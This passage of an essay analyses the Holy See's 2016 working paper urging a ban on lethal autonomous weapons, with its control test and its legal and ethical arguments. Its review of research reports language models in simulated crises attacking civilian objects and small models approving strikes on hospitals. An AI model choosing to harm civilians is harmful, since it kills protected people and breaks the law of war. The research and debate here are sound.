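# The Holy See's 2016 working paper on prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons

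## What is the working paper, and why did the Holy See write it?

*Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* is a working paper that the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, submitted to an intergovernmental meeting in Geneva in April 2016. The paper defines lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons that can identify, select and act on a target without human supervision. The Holy See asked governments to prohibit them before any existed.

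The paper is dated 7 April 2016 and fills five pages in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's 2017 collection, *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. Its only named author is the Permanent Observer Mission of the Holy See in Geneva, the office that represents the Holy See at the United Nations there. The mission began by sorting robots according to how far people can supervise, predict and confine them. It then warned of blurred responsibility, hacking and an arms race, argued that machines cannot properly apply the law of war, and discussed trust between nations and the fight against terrorism. In the closing lines, the mission called for "a courageous decision" to prohibit LAWS, as governments had prohibited other weapons, but asked only for caution in research and development.

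### The treaty and its consensus rule

The mission addressed that request to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that governments adopted in Geneva in October 1980. The CCW bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. In April 2016, 122 states belonged to the treaty, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to *Third UN meeting opens April 11* (2016), a briefing from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organizations that wanted a ban on LAWS.

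The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single government formally objects. In practice, agreements tend to go no further than the most reluctant party will accept. In 1996 the parties agreed only on a weak amendment on landmines, and Canada then began separate talks that produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after a CCW conference failed to deal with them in 2006, and those talks led to a treaty in 2008.

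The April 2016 meeting had even less power. It was an informal meeting of experts, the third on LAWS after those of 2014 and 2015, and its mandate, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), allowed up to five days of discussion. The chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, would write a report "in his personal capacity", which committed no government to anything. Participants could agree, again by consensus, on recommendations for further work, which the treaty's Fifth Review Conference would consider in December. They could not adopt the ban the Holy See wanted or open negotiations on one, so the Holy See's real target was the December conference.

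The Holy See is a full party to the CCW, although its mission's name includes the word "observer". That word refers to its status at the United Nations, where it has been a permanent observer state since 1964. A 2004 General Assembly resolution, reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*, lets it speak, reply and circulate documents there but not vote. *The Holy See at the United Nations*, an article from the Catholic aid agency CNEWA, quotes Archbishop Celestino Migliore, a former observer in New York, as saying that this "is our choice". A state need not belong to the UN to join the CCW, and the Holy See joined on 22 July 1997, according to the UN's official record of parties, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. Its objection can therefore block a decision in CCW meetings, just as one from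 France or India can.

The 2016 paper's request for an outright ban was in keeping with the Holy See's record in disarmament diplomacy. In a declaration attached to its accession, the Holy See called the recent changes to the mine protocol "insufficient and inadequate" and said it was joining to support a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Later, in 2011–2012, it and Zambia jointly coordinated work on the general status and operation of the cluster munitions treaty, according to the Monitor, which tracks how states carry out that treaty.

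International humanitarian law (IHL) is the body of rules on how wars may be fought. Two of those rules recur throughout the Holy See's texts. Distinction means that attackers may aim at combatants and military objects but not at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Suppose an ammunition truck is standing beside a block of flats. Under distinction, the commander may target the truck but not the residents. Under proportionality, the commander must also judge whether destroying the truck at that moment is worth the deaths it will probably cause next door. If twenty families are at home and the truck is nearly empty, it may not be.

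### From drones to a call for prohibition

The Holy See had been working towards the 2016 paper for two and a half years. In November 2013 the CCW parties agreed to start discussing LAWS, and Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then head of the Holy See's Geneva mission, supported the plan at the same meeting. Tomasi (2013), in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013*, spent one paragraph on autonomous weapons, objecting that pre-programmed systems cannot make moral judgments about life and death. Nearly all the rest concerned armed drones. Tomasi asked who answers for an unlawful strike when the pilot is thousands of miles away, and whether low risk to one side makes war more attractive. Several of the later arguments against LAWS already appear in this statement, applied to drones, which were in daily use. Tomasi also warned that a human operator is not enough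 if that person lacks the training or time to decide well.

The first meeting of experts followed in May 2014. In a speech reproduced in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), Tomasi asked the delegates whether machines, however well programmed to comply with IHL, could truly replace humans in decisions over life and death, and told them "the answer is no."

Tomasi gave two kinds of reason for that answer. First, he argued that telling a combatant from a civilian, or weighing military gain against human suffering, is not a technical matter that programmers can reduce to code. Better technology might weaken that argument, but it would not affect his second, which was that even a machine able to comply with distinction and proportionality would be unacceptable because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the killing. He also responded to the argument that someone else will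 build these weapons if we do not. He said that smaller states and armed groups probably could not develop complex systems alone but could copy them once a large state had done so, which made restraint by the large states more urgent. He urged governments to act early, as they had on blinding lasers, but he did not yet use the word "prohibition".

In the *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* that November, Tomasi (2014) asked the parties to renew the mandate and to preserve an official record of statements and documents. The mission then contributed a substantial document, *The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems - Ethical Questions*, dated 16 April 2015.

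At eleven printed pages, the 2015 paper is the fullest of these texts. The mission treated IHL as necessary but insufficient. A robot might satisfy distinction and proportionality, it argued, and still traumatize a population that lives under machines able to pick a target at any moment. Most of the paper is a list of ethical considerations, among them the need for prudence in the sense of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas (the virtue of applying general principles to particular cases), the lure of power for its own sake, and the widening gap between rich and poor states. From these the mission drew three grounds for a ban:

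- **Loss of responsibility.** A commander whose autonomous weapon kills civilians can blame a software bug, a design fault or jammed communications. The mission held that final responsibility still lies with whoever put the machine into action. Its worry was that this person could easily deny it, and that the prospect of impunity would encourage use.
- **Dehumanization.** All war dehumanizes, but soldiers on the spot can still show compassion or open a way to reconciliation. Machines outside effective human control remove those occasions.
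- **Politicians ceding decisions to machines.** Leaders whom the speed of their weapons outpaces, and whose performance dazzles them, may end up letting the machines dictate military policy. In the mission's phrase, "the decider decides not to decide anymore".

The last of these is the most speculative, because the mission gave no example of a government losing control in this way. It does not reappear in the 2016 paper.

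The 2015 paper would ban "the conjunction of potential lethality with a possible loss of effective control", rather than autonomy as such. The mission defined an autonomous weapon as one able to adopt behaviour that its user had neither foreseen nor prescribed, so the ban would cover every such weapon. It would also cover a simpler machine, such as a sentry gun that follows one fixed rule and never learns, if its operators could lose the ability to stop it.

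The problem with this formula is the word "possible". Elsewhere in the same paper, the mission noted that no software, however sophisticated, can absolutely guarantee against forbidden behaviour, and that complex systems are open to bugs and hacking. Taken literally, the formula would therefore cover a great many computerized weapons already in service. A looser reading needs a standard for how much risk of losing control is too much, which the 2015 paper doesn't provide. The following year, the mission tried to spell out the conditions under which control is "significant".

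### A position for December

The 2016 text is less than half as long for a procedural reason. When the CCW parties renewed the mandate in November 2015, they added the clause about recommendations to the Review Conference. *Bombing, burning and killer robots*, a report by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, called this the only new element in an essentially unchanged mandate. It still changed what delegations had to do, because a government could attend a seminar without a position but needed one if the meeting was to recommend anything. Biontino asked delegations to set out their positions, and the programme of work reserved the opening morning for this.

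Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, presented the working paper that morning, 11 April, explicitly as an answer to the chair's request. The mission had already recommended a prohibition in 2015, but its paper that year had "Ethical Questions" in the title. The 2016 title includes "Supporting the Prohibition", and the paper's last sentence calls on the CCW by name to act.

On the eve of the meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted only nine governments in favour of a ban: Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Pakistan, the State of Palestine and Zimbabwe. Just six of them could take part in a CCW decision as parties. Egypt had signed the treaty without ratifying it, and UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* still showed Ghana and Zimbabwe outside the treaty in 2025.

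In the speech, as reproduced in Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer*, Jurkovič argued mainly for prevention. He told the meeting that governments had usually restricted a weapon only after "grave human tragedies", naming nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel landmines. By then, he said, people had already suffered enormously, but with LAWS governments still had the chance to act first. The premise that such weapons did not yet exist was widely shared. The previous November, the United States had spoken of "broad agreement" on this point.

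The historical pattern is real, and it supports acting early on a weapon that there is already reason to fear, but it can't provide that reason. The evidence against mines and cluster munitions was the injured people in hospitals, whereas in 2016 the harm from LAWS was a forecast based on the mission's other arguments about law and ethics. An early ban also needs an agreed description of what is to be banned, and the meeting spent all of the next day, 12 April, trying to move "towards a working definition".

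The ban on blinding lasers would have been the better precedent. The CCW parties adopted it in 1995, before any state had acquired or used the weapons, which shows that this treaty can prohibit a weapon in advance. Tomasi had cited the ban in 2014, but Jurkovič did not mention it, and the working paper refers only generally to weapons that the CCW had prohibited.

The paper reached a wider public late in 2017, when the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, a Catholic body near Geneva, published the collection edited by its director, Alice de La Rochefoucauld, and Stefano Saldi of the mission. They reprinted the 2014 speech, both papers and Jurkovič's presentation alongside three essays by Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur in Belgium. De La Rochefoucauld acknowledged in her introduction that Catholic social teaching had not addressed these weapons before, though she thought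 its general principles answered most of the questions they raise. The mission apparently had academic help in applying those principles. Lambert's first essay and the 2015 paper start from nearly the same definition of a robot, and Lambert's principle of "anthropological consistency", which tests a technology by whether it remains compatible with what a human being is, closely resembles the 2015 paper's "anthropological coherence". Lambert may have helped with the drafting, but the mission put only its own name on the text.

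## When does the paper say an armed robot is under human control, and can a machine obey the law of war?

The definition that opens the 2016 paper turns on the absence of human supervision, and it takes in very different machines. One autonomous weapon might follow a fixed program throughout its life. Another might learn from its surroundings and rewrite its own code, and the mission warned that such a robot could redefine its own objectives without any person's involvement. In the text that de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprinted, the mission therefore described an armed robot by three features:

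1. The degree and duration of supervision. A robot may run unsupervised permanently or only for a time. If only for a time, a person can end the autonomous mode from outside, or a system inside the robot can hand control back.
2. The predictability of its behaviour, meaning whether people know everything the robot could do.
3. The environment, which includes its geographical boundaries, the people and goods inside them, and all likely events.

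A robot is predictable in this sense if people know its full range of actions, even if they don't know which one it will take next. Lambert, the Namur professor whose essays appear in the same collection, compared this to tossing a coin, where everyone knows that it will land heads or tails but nobody knows which. The mission saw no particular problem with an unarmed robot of this kind in a known environment, as long as its behaviour was lawful and ethical.

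### The test for "significant" control

The mission wrote that human control over a partly autonomous robot can be "significant" if a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, the environment is "perfectly circumscribed and known", and people know all the robot's possible behaviours. Strictly read, this means that meeting all three conditions is enough, but not that each one is required. However, the mission added that an armed robot is likely to raise serious legal or ethical problems if it is unsupervised or works in an open environment. *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a legal analysis by Mauri, adopts the mission's notion of control and treats a weapon that fails any of the conditions as outside that control, which is the more natural reading.

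The mission's only worked example is an unarmed repair robot that enters a nuclear power plant with a well-marked perimeter. The robot can reprogram itself, so nobody can list what it might do there, and confining it to the plant is therefore not enough. The mission accepted that repair and rescue robots need some freedom, but thought the danger of this one was obvious.

Suppose a warship has a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles over a stretch of sea that the crew has cleared. An officer can switch it off. Its program is fixed, so the crew knows that it can only track fast objects on a collision course and shoot at them. No sea is "perfectly" known, but this gun comes about as close to meeting the conditions as a real weapon can. In a paper for the April meeting, the ICRC (2016), the Red Cross body that promotes IHL, said such weapons had been manageable because their outcomes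 were fairly predictable, partly due to the limits armed forces put on their use. It said this predictability might disappear with more complex tasks or more changeable surroundings.

A munition with no radio link that spends an hour over an inhabited district searching for armoured vehicles is such a case. It might satisfy the condition on behaviour if its program is fixed, but it fails the other two because nobody can switch it off and people come and go in the streets below. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) identifies the same danger in systems whose workings their users cannot see, because beyond the range of a connection there may be no one who could halt a mistaken attack.

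A weapon can be too fast to control even when a human has a link to it. Mauri counts a supervised weapon as uncontrolled if it works too fast for a human to react effectively, because he reads the Holy See as wanting control over each particular engagement. The ship gun is a harder case because its officer can keep it off when an airliner is due but may have no time to stop an individual shot. Mauri did not have to settle this, since he analysed only weapons used against people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also notes that autonomous military systems may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene.

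The gun also exposes a tension in the 2016 paper, which ends by asking for a general prohibition on autonomous weapons. If such a weapon can be under significant human control, it is unclear why all of them should be prohibited. One possible answer is that the definition of LAWS excludes supervised weapons, so the ban does not cover a gun with an officer standing over it. But the ban would then also exclude an armed drone hunting over a city, as long as someone held an abort button, even though the drone plainly fails the condition on the environment. A better reading is that the ban covers every lethal weapon that fails the test. This reading fits the 2015 paper's concern about losing effective control and gives the test a purpose. However, the mission never said this, and anyone drafting a treaty would need to know whether it was what the mission meant.

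In his 2017 essay, Lambert gave a finer classification, with four classes based on whether people take part in a robot's programming, its piloting, the supervision of that piloting, and its learning.

| Class | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Direct its programming, piloting and learning | Most aerial drones in use in 2017 |
| Supervised | Let it pilot itself, but can step in | The ship gun |
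| Autonomous | Cannot step in once it is running, though they may have fixed its program and its area | The unlinked munition |
| Innovative | Do not supervise its programming or its learning | The self-reprogramming repair robot |

The classes overlap because a robot that someone watches from outside may still be rewriting its own code. Lambert called this "weak" supervision and said that supervision is significant only if people also control the programming and learning. He wanted a ban on innovative weapons. Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi of the mission also wrote of prohibiting "innovative armed robots, i.e., LAWS" in their editorial for the same volume.

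That is narrower than what the 2016 paper requested. The munition over the inhabited district has a fixed program, so it is not innovative, and a ban on innovative weapons would not cover it. Lambert did warn that law and ethics must also deal with robots that are autonomous but not innovative. However, the munition may not be a robot by his definition, since he excluded cruise missiles on the ground that users can normally recover a robot.

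Article 36 (2016), the British group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", proposed four elements of such control in its paper for the April meeting: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the goal, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement, with the potential to intervene in time; and a framework of accountability. These overlap with the mission's test, but Article 36 treated control as a matter of degree. It accepted that complete predictability may be impossible, as it already is with ordinary weapons, and argued that in equally complex surroundings, humans have less control over an operation that covers a larger area or lasts longer.

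This is easier to apply to real weapons, because a commander can compare a ten-minute search with a ten-hour one. But someone must still decide how much control is enough, and Article 36 left that to negotiation. The mission did set a standard, but if "perfectly" is taken literally, the standard is so strict that even the ship gun doesn't meet it.

### Why the mission thought machines could not apply the law

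The mission argues that artificial intelligence cannot replace a person in meeting the requirements of international humanitarian law. It begins its legal argument by warning that people fascinated by how well robots perform may come to believe otherwise.

The Holy See argued that a machine could not properly apply proportionality even if it could correctly tell combatants from civilians, which "does not happen by itself". Proportionality, it said, requires "careful judgment involving unquantifiable concepts". In the case of the ammunition truck beside the flats, sensors might count the families at home, but no sensor measures how much the truck's destruction is worth or how many deaths would be too many.

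The mission was right not to assume that a machine could comply with the principle of distinction. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, told the April meeting that a system must be aware of its situation before it can comply. A draft resolution before the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) separated distinction from proportionality, as the mission had. According to the draft, well-designed weapons could comply with distinction, but judgements of proportionality rest on values and interpretation rather than numbers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is more favourable to the weapons, arguing that critics misunderstand distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

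The mission also argued, more generally, that respecting a law sometimes requires a person to go beyond its letter to preserve its spirit, for instance when something happens that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. It held that programmers cannot give a machine this ability, because a program does what its instructions prescribe. Even a machine that can reprogram itself "would still follow the rules" that govern the reprogramming. The 2015 paper had asked how anyone could program a system to transgress its own rules.

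To support this point, the mission asked whether it would be "legitimate or even possible" to replace a judge with a machine. Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, can help derive verdicts from norms, but according to the 2015 paper, judges must also decide what the facts amount to in law, fill gaps, and deal with conflicting norms. Lambert also cited the jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty, who expected robots to become indispensable to the courts but thought that justice also depends on doubt, which sometimes leads a court to refrain from punishing.

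The argument had some influence on the campaign for a ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic IHRC, quotes the mission's 2015 statement that "Prudential judgement cannot be put into algorithms". The two organizations themselves concluded more cautiously that it would be "very difficult" for a fully autonomous weapon to exercise such judgement, however much data it could process.

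### What if the machines improve?

Defenders of autonomous weapons focus on how well a weapon performs, and performance can improve. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, had already shown how a weapon might handle proportionality by treating civilian harm and military advantage separately. A machine can estimate civilian harm, because armed forces already do this with data on a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on context. If a strike on a command post is expected to kill five civilians, destroying the post gains more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

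They suggested that a person should set a limit on expected civilian deaths in advance. In intense fighting, for example, the commander might allow a weapon to attack a tank if it calculates that the attack would kill no more than one civilian. The commander could change the limit before launch or by remote link, and a more advanced weapon might raise it by itself if it detected a concentration of tanks. They also stressed that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, from anyone. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

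The ceiling is a number, but a person sets it using the kind of judgement the mission described, and the machine only applies it. Schmitt and Thurnher largely conceded this. They doubted that machines would soon make robust assessments of military advantage on their own, and expected humans to keep making the real decision when they programmed or launched the weapon. This also explains why two lawyers, in an exchange reported by Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), could agree that no machine could then do the proportionality analysis but disagree about whether using an autonomous weapon would be unlawful.

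More recently, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes growing agreement that people may exercise their judgement before deployment. If so, the dispute with the mission is largely about how long that judgement remains valid. For the ship gun, it only has to remain valid until the crew next checks the surrounding sea. For the munition, a bus may unload beside the tank half an hour after launch, or the enemy may begin to surrender, which makes destroying the tank less valuable. Without a communications link, nobody can lower the limit on acceptable civilian harm in response.

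Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, rejected the mission's premise, arguing that targeting decisions do not involve subjective value judgements that a machine would be unable to make. But he attached demanding conditions. Governments would have to agree on how to interpret certain rules for machines and how to compare a machine's performance with a human's, and someone would have to update the weapon constantly on military advantage. The last condition rules out the unlinked munition unless it can gather that information itself.

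Mauri calls the claim that machines are not good enough a "technological objection" and says it is "inevitably temporary". Recent tests of language models, which learn from large amounts of text, give some idea of how far the objection still holds. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall let GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. All three models attacked civilian objects in some runs. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on.

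*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, recommended a lawful course in 92% of the situations where a legal constraint applied. Three small models that could run on a laptop did so in only 31% to 38.5%, and compressing them to save memory cut one model's score from 31% to 7.5%. These results matter because a weapon without a communications link has to carry its computer with it. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without accounting for the hospitals' legal protection, while the leading models tended to make errors in subtler cases, such as judging proportionality when several objectives competed.

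A score of 92% is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that machines cannot do this work, but it does not settle the argument about unquantifiable concepts. To grade the answers, Li and colleagues had three experts in military law turn proportionality into a checklist that compares expected advantage with expected harm. Three of the nine models then applied the checklist to their own answers and the other models'. The score therefore measures agreement with a checklist, and the mission argued that no checklist captures the rule. The study also gives no human score for comparison.

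The claim about letter and spirit has held up less well. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave people and models cases in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to keep out noisy pets, and the question is whether a customer breaks the rule by bringing a well-behaved service dog or a squawking parrot. The models weighed both wording and purpose, much as people did, even in cases the researchers wrote after the models' training had ended. Both people and models relied slightly less on the wording in these new cases than in the published ones.

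This exposes a gap in the mission's reasoning. A language model follows rules, but they are rules of arithmetic for processing text, and "no dogs" is not among them. It can set aside the letter of the restaurant's rule without breaking any of its own. The mission was thinking of a machine whose program *is* the law, written in formal logic, and it may well have been right about such a machine. Still, a language model's ability to judge the case of a stranger's dog doesn't show that it could judge when to call off an attack.

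Studies closer to the work of a court are less reassuring. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and about 250 people what would be reasonable in 25 situations, such as the length of a police traffic stop. The models' answers broadly followed the human ones but varied less. The models also occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, as the mission had predicted, and they tended to favour governments and corporations. A similar bias in targeting could favour the armed force using the weapon, though the study did not test this.

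*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) likewise finds that people disagree with one another far more than models do about how to fill gaps in legal texts. Uniformity may be welcome in a court, where like cases should be decided alike, but in a fleet of weapons it means that every weapon can repeat the same mistake. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions and concluded that AI aids had so far affected them modestly at most.

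The mission asked whether replacing a judge would be "legitimate or even possible", which joins two claims that need different support. Whether it is possible depends on what machines can do, and the mission's categorical answer on that point looks weaker than it did in 2016. The claim about legitimacy rests on what machines are. Lambert thought that a machine could imitate a human capacity without possessing it, however many tests the imitation passed. Similarly, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* holds that machines cannot properly be said to "decide" or "choose" at all.

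Article 36 put this second claim most clearly in legal terms. IHL addresses the people who plan and decide on attacks, so a machine never applies the law. It carries out a process whose results a commander has to foresee and judge. Better software cannot weaken this argument, because the argument does not depend on what software can do. But it supports less than the mission wanted, because a commander could judge each attack, as the argument requires, and then let an autonomous weapon carry out the attack. Article 36 itself accepted that existing law does not restrict such weapons very tightly.

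## What ethical and political grounds does the paper give for a ban, and do they hold?

The legal argument cannot support a ban by itself, so the case for one depends heavily on the ethical and political grounds, which take up more of the 2016 paper than the law does. The mission argued that autonomous weapons would help people escape responsibility, remove human encounters from war, and make nations less secure without defeating terrorism. It also objected to machines making life-and-death decisions, but said little about why.

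Remotely piloted drones are a useful comparison because a person flies them and decides when to fire. An objection that applies equally to these drones may still be a good one, but it is a reason to restrict both kinds of weapon, not just autonomous ones.

### Responsibility

In the text that de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprinted, the mission repeated its 2015 warning that users could blame a malfunction when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. It added that some authorities, knowing they had this excuse, would take less care to avoid such deaths. It also argued that technology psychologically distances people from the harm they do, as when someone abuses a stranger on a social network and never sees the effect. The mission concluded that an autonomous weapon "necessarily induces a form of lack of accountability".

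"Necessarily" is too strong, as the mission's own 2015 paper helps to show. In it, the mission quoted an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. On this principle, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a town is responsible for what it does there. The slogan in the title of Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), a report on the latest UN talks, is true but irrelevant, since nobody needs to punish the machine if a court can punish the person who launched it. Mauri describes lawyers who think existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Some of them would hold the developers responsible as well as the commander, because developers may decide what a weapon will attack long before anyone launches it.

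War crimes usually require a guilty mind, however, which the maxim does not establish. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagined an autonomous weapon sinking a cruise ship or bringing down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case no one would be criminally liable. *Mind the Gap* (2015), published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's law clinic, had found serious obstacles to holding individuals liable under civil law too.

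At the International Criminal Court, the gap is even wider. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court's founding treaty requires both intent and knowledge, and the judges in the *Katanga* case declined to extend liability to people who merely foresee a risk and accept it. Such people are close to the official the mission was worried about, who does not mean to kill civilians but no longer takes much care to avoid it.

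The same rule would protect an equally careless artillery officer, and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller bases an objection on this point. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, so Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a problem only if they cause more deaths for which no one is accountable than human soldiers already do. He expects them to cause fewer such deaths because he expects them to make fewer mistakes.

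Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepted that the accountability gap already exists but saw no reason to treat it as inevitable. She also rejected the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. Armed forces mostly combine people with machines, so errors arise from their interaction, and nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the machines' record. After a bad strike, the officer who estimated the casualties can blame pressure from the commander, and the commander can blame the intelligence. AI adds programmers and the workers who label training data to this chain.

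Bo's main example is Lavender, an AI system that Israeli forces used in Gaza to nominate people as targets. One source told the magazine *+972* that personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon by the mission's definition, because a person approves each strike, so responsibility can evidently weaken even when a human makes the final decision. But Bo also notes that in some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot although automated systems had taken over much of the flying. When she wrote, no one had yet prosecuted a war crime involving autonomous weapons or AI-assisted targeting, so neither side could cite a verdict.

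A recent case shows how an autonomous weapon can both obscure and reveal what its users intended. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators concluded that Russian personnel had programmed the approximate destination. Once the drone arrived, they found, its software took over and looked for objects such as propane tanks to steer into. The investigators belong to one side of the war, but they had recovered unencrypted chips from drones that failed to explode, and the code showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to attack.

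If they are right, somebody chose to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, and that person can hardly blame the software for seeking out fuel tanks. But the drone's users could call the three deaths from the crash into the wall an accident. The mission predicted that excuse, though the pilot of an ordinary drone could also use it.

The mission identified a real incentive for carelessness. But governments could remove it without a ban by making commanders or states pay for any harm their weapons cause, whether or not the weapons malfunction. Crootof looked to tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to do this. The mission did not explain why such a rule would be insufficient.

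### The human encounter

The mission's second ground is that removing human fighters from the battlefield also removes whatever might happen when one person sees another's face. It argued that real empathy means feeling in one's own body what someone else feels in theirs. A machine has no body in this sense, so it is not open to forgiveness or to an unexpected chance of reconciliation.

The 2015 paper traces this idea to the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that meeting another person face to face is one of the experiences that awaken conscience. It also addresses the suggestion that engineers could program a machine to detect emotions and respond kindly. The mission replied that empathy means being moved by another person's misery and sharing the burden, which is more than reacting to signs on a face.

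The obvious objection is that soldiers also bring vengeance and panic to war, and machines do not. In 2015 the mission responded to the point about vengeance, saying that officers and soldiers who have seriously absorbed the law and are sensitive to human values can do much to reduce the barbarity of war. This is true, but it compares machines with the best soldiers, whereas the objection was about soldiers who commit massacres. Tomasi had given a better answer in 2014. He admitted that people apply compassion imperfectly in the heat of war, but cited studies suggesting that human beings are innately averse to killing. If so, even a badly trained soldier may hesitate.

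Another reply, from Bo, is that human failings persist when machines replace soldiers, because they enter the machine through its training data and its designers' assumptions. A targeting system may, for example, treat regular changes of phone number as one sign that someone is a combatant. Although a machine does not desire revenge, it will carry out the orders of a commander who does, and no soldier will be on the spot to refuse.

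Discussing the 2014 speech, Mauri points out that even a human soldier has no legal duty to spare a legitimate target. A sniper who decides not to fire on a sleeping enemy is showing mercy that the law does not demand. Mauri therefore gives the argument moral weight at best. He adds that once the conditions for an attack are met, a machine will go ahead unless one of them changes, whereas the sniper can still change his mind.

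The loss of a person's last chance to hold fire is a narrower and stronger objection to autonomous weapons than the mission's argument about faces. Artillery crews have fired at people they could not see for more than a century, so an objection to killing without seeing a face would apply to most modern warfare. A drone pilot thousands of miles from the target can watch a man playing with his children and decide to wait, but an autonomous weapon removes that last opportunity. How much this matters depends on how often people decide to wait, and the mission gave no estimate.

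### Delegating life and death

Many people's first objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine should not decide who dies. Tomasi made this his central point in 2014, but the 2016 paper gives it only a subordinate clause, which notes that such a weapon "delegates to a machine the decision of life or death". The rest of the sentence concerns the danger that users will hide their responsibility, and the mission went on to discuss that danger. It later mentioned people's anxiety at the thought of machines deciding about their lives, which is a different objection.

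To isolate the issue, Mauri proposes a case in which an autonomous weapon kills an enemy combatant. The law permits the attack, the weapon has identified its target correctly and taken the required precautions, and there is no doubt about who is responsible. Mauri believes the Holy See's position still condemns this killing and, judging by all its statements, he is probably right.

The condemnation is much harder to find in the 2016 paper alone. In this case nobody is evading responsibility or has hacked the weapon, and the claim that such weapons do not bring lasting peace is about policy, not about this man's death. The argument from empathy still applies, since a soldier might have shown mercy. But if the combatant was shooting at a column of refugees and any decent soldier would have killed him at once, the lost chance of mercy counts for little, and the subordinate clause is the only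 ground left for the condemnation.

Other writers have tried to supply the missing argument. In their editorial for the 2017 volume, Abi Ghanem and Saldi wrote that for a machine a human person is "only a set of numbers", interchangeable with any other object. Mauri collects several related views, including those of Christof Heyns and Peter Asaro. Heyns, formerly the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, compared autonomous weapons to a "mechanized pesticide". Asaro argued that a killing has meaning only if someone does it for a reason, and that machines cannot understand the significance of what they do. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit scholastic writing on the ICRC's blog, argued that a human may authorize the weapon's deployment, but at the moment of death no one "holds that death in conscience and chooses it".

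A defender of the weapons can reply that a bullet doesn't understand death either, and that the commander supplies the reason for the killing. This reply works if the commander sends the weapon after one particular man, but less well if the order is to search an area for anyone who fits a description. In that case the commander has chosen only a category, and nobody has considered the person who dies. This is a real moral difference between an autonomous weapon and a piloted drone, although landmines have the same feature, and the Holy See wanted to ban those too.

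Whether the difference justifies a ban depends on what one would give up for it. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts think they are safer. If those experts are right, a ban would mean accepting more civilian deaths so that a human makes each decision. Some people would accept that, as they accept other limits on how to win a war. The mission never discussed this trade-off, perhaps because it did not believe that machines would perform so well.

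Mauri acknowledges that the argument depends on the target being human, so it does not readily extend to a weapon that attacks missiles or empty vehicles. It could support a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, which is narrower than the general prohibition the mission requested.

### Security and trust between nations

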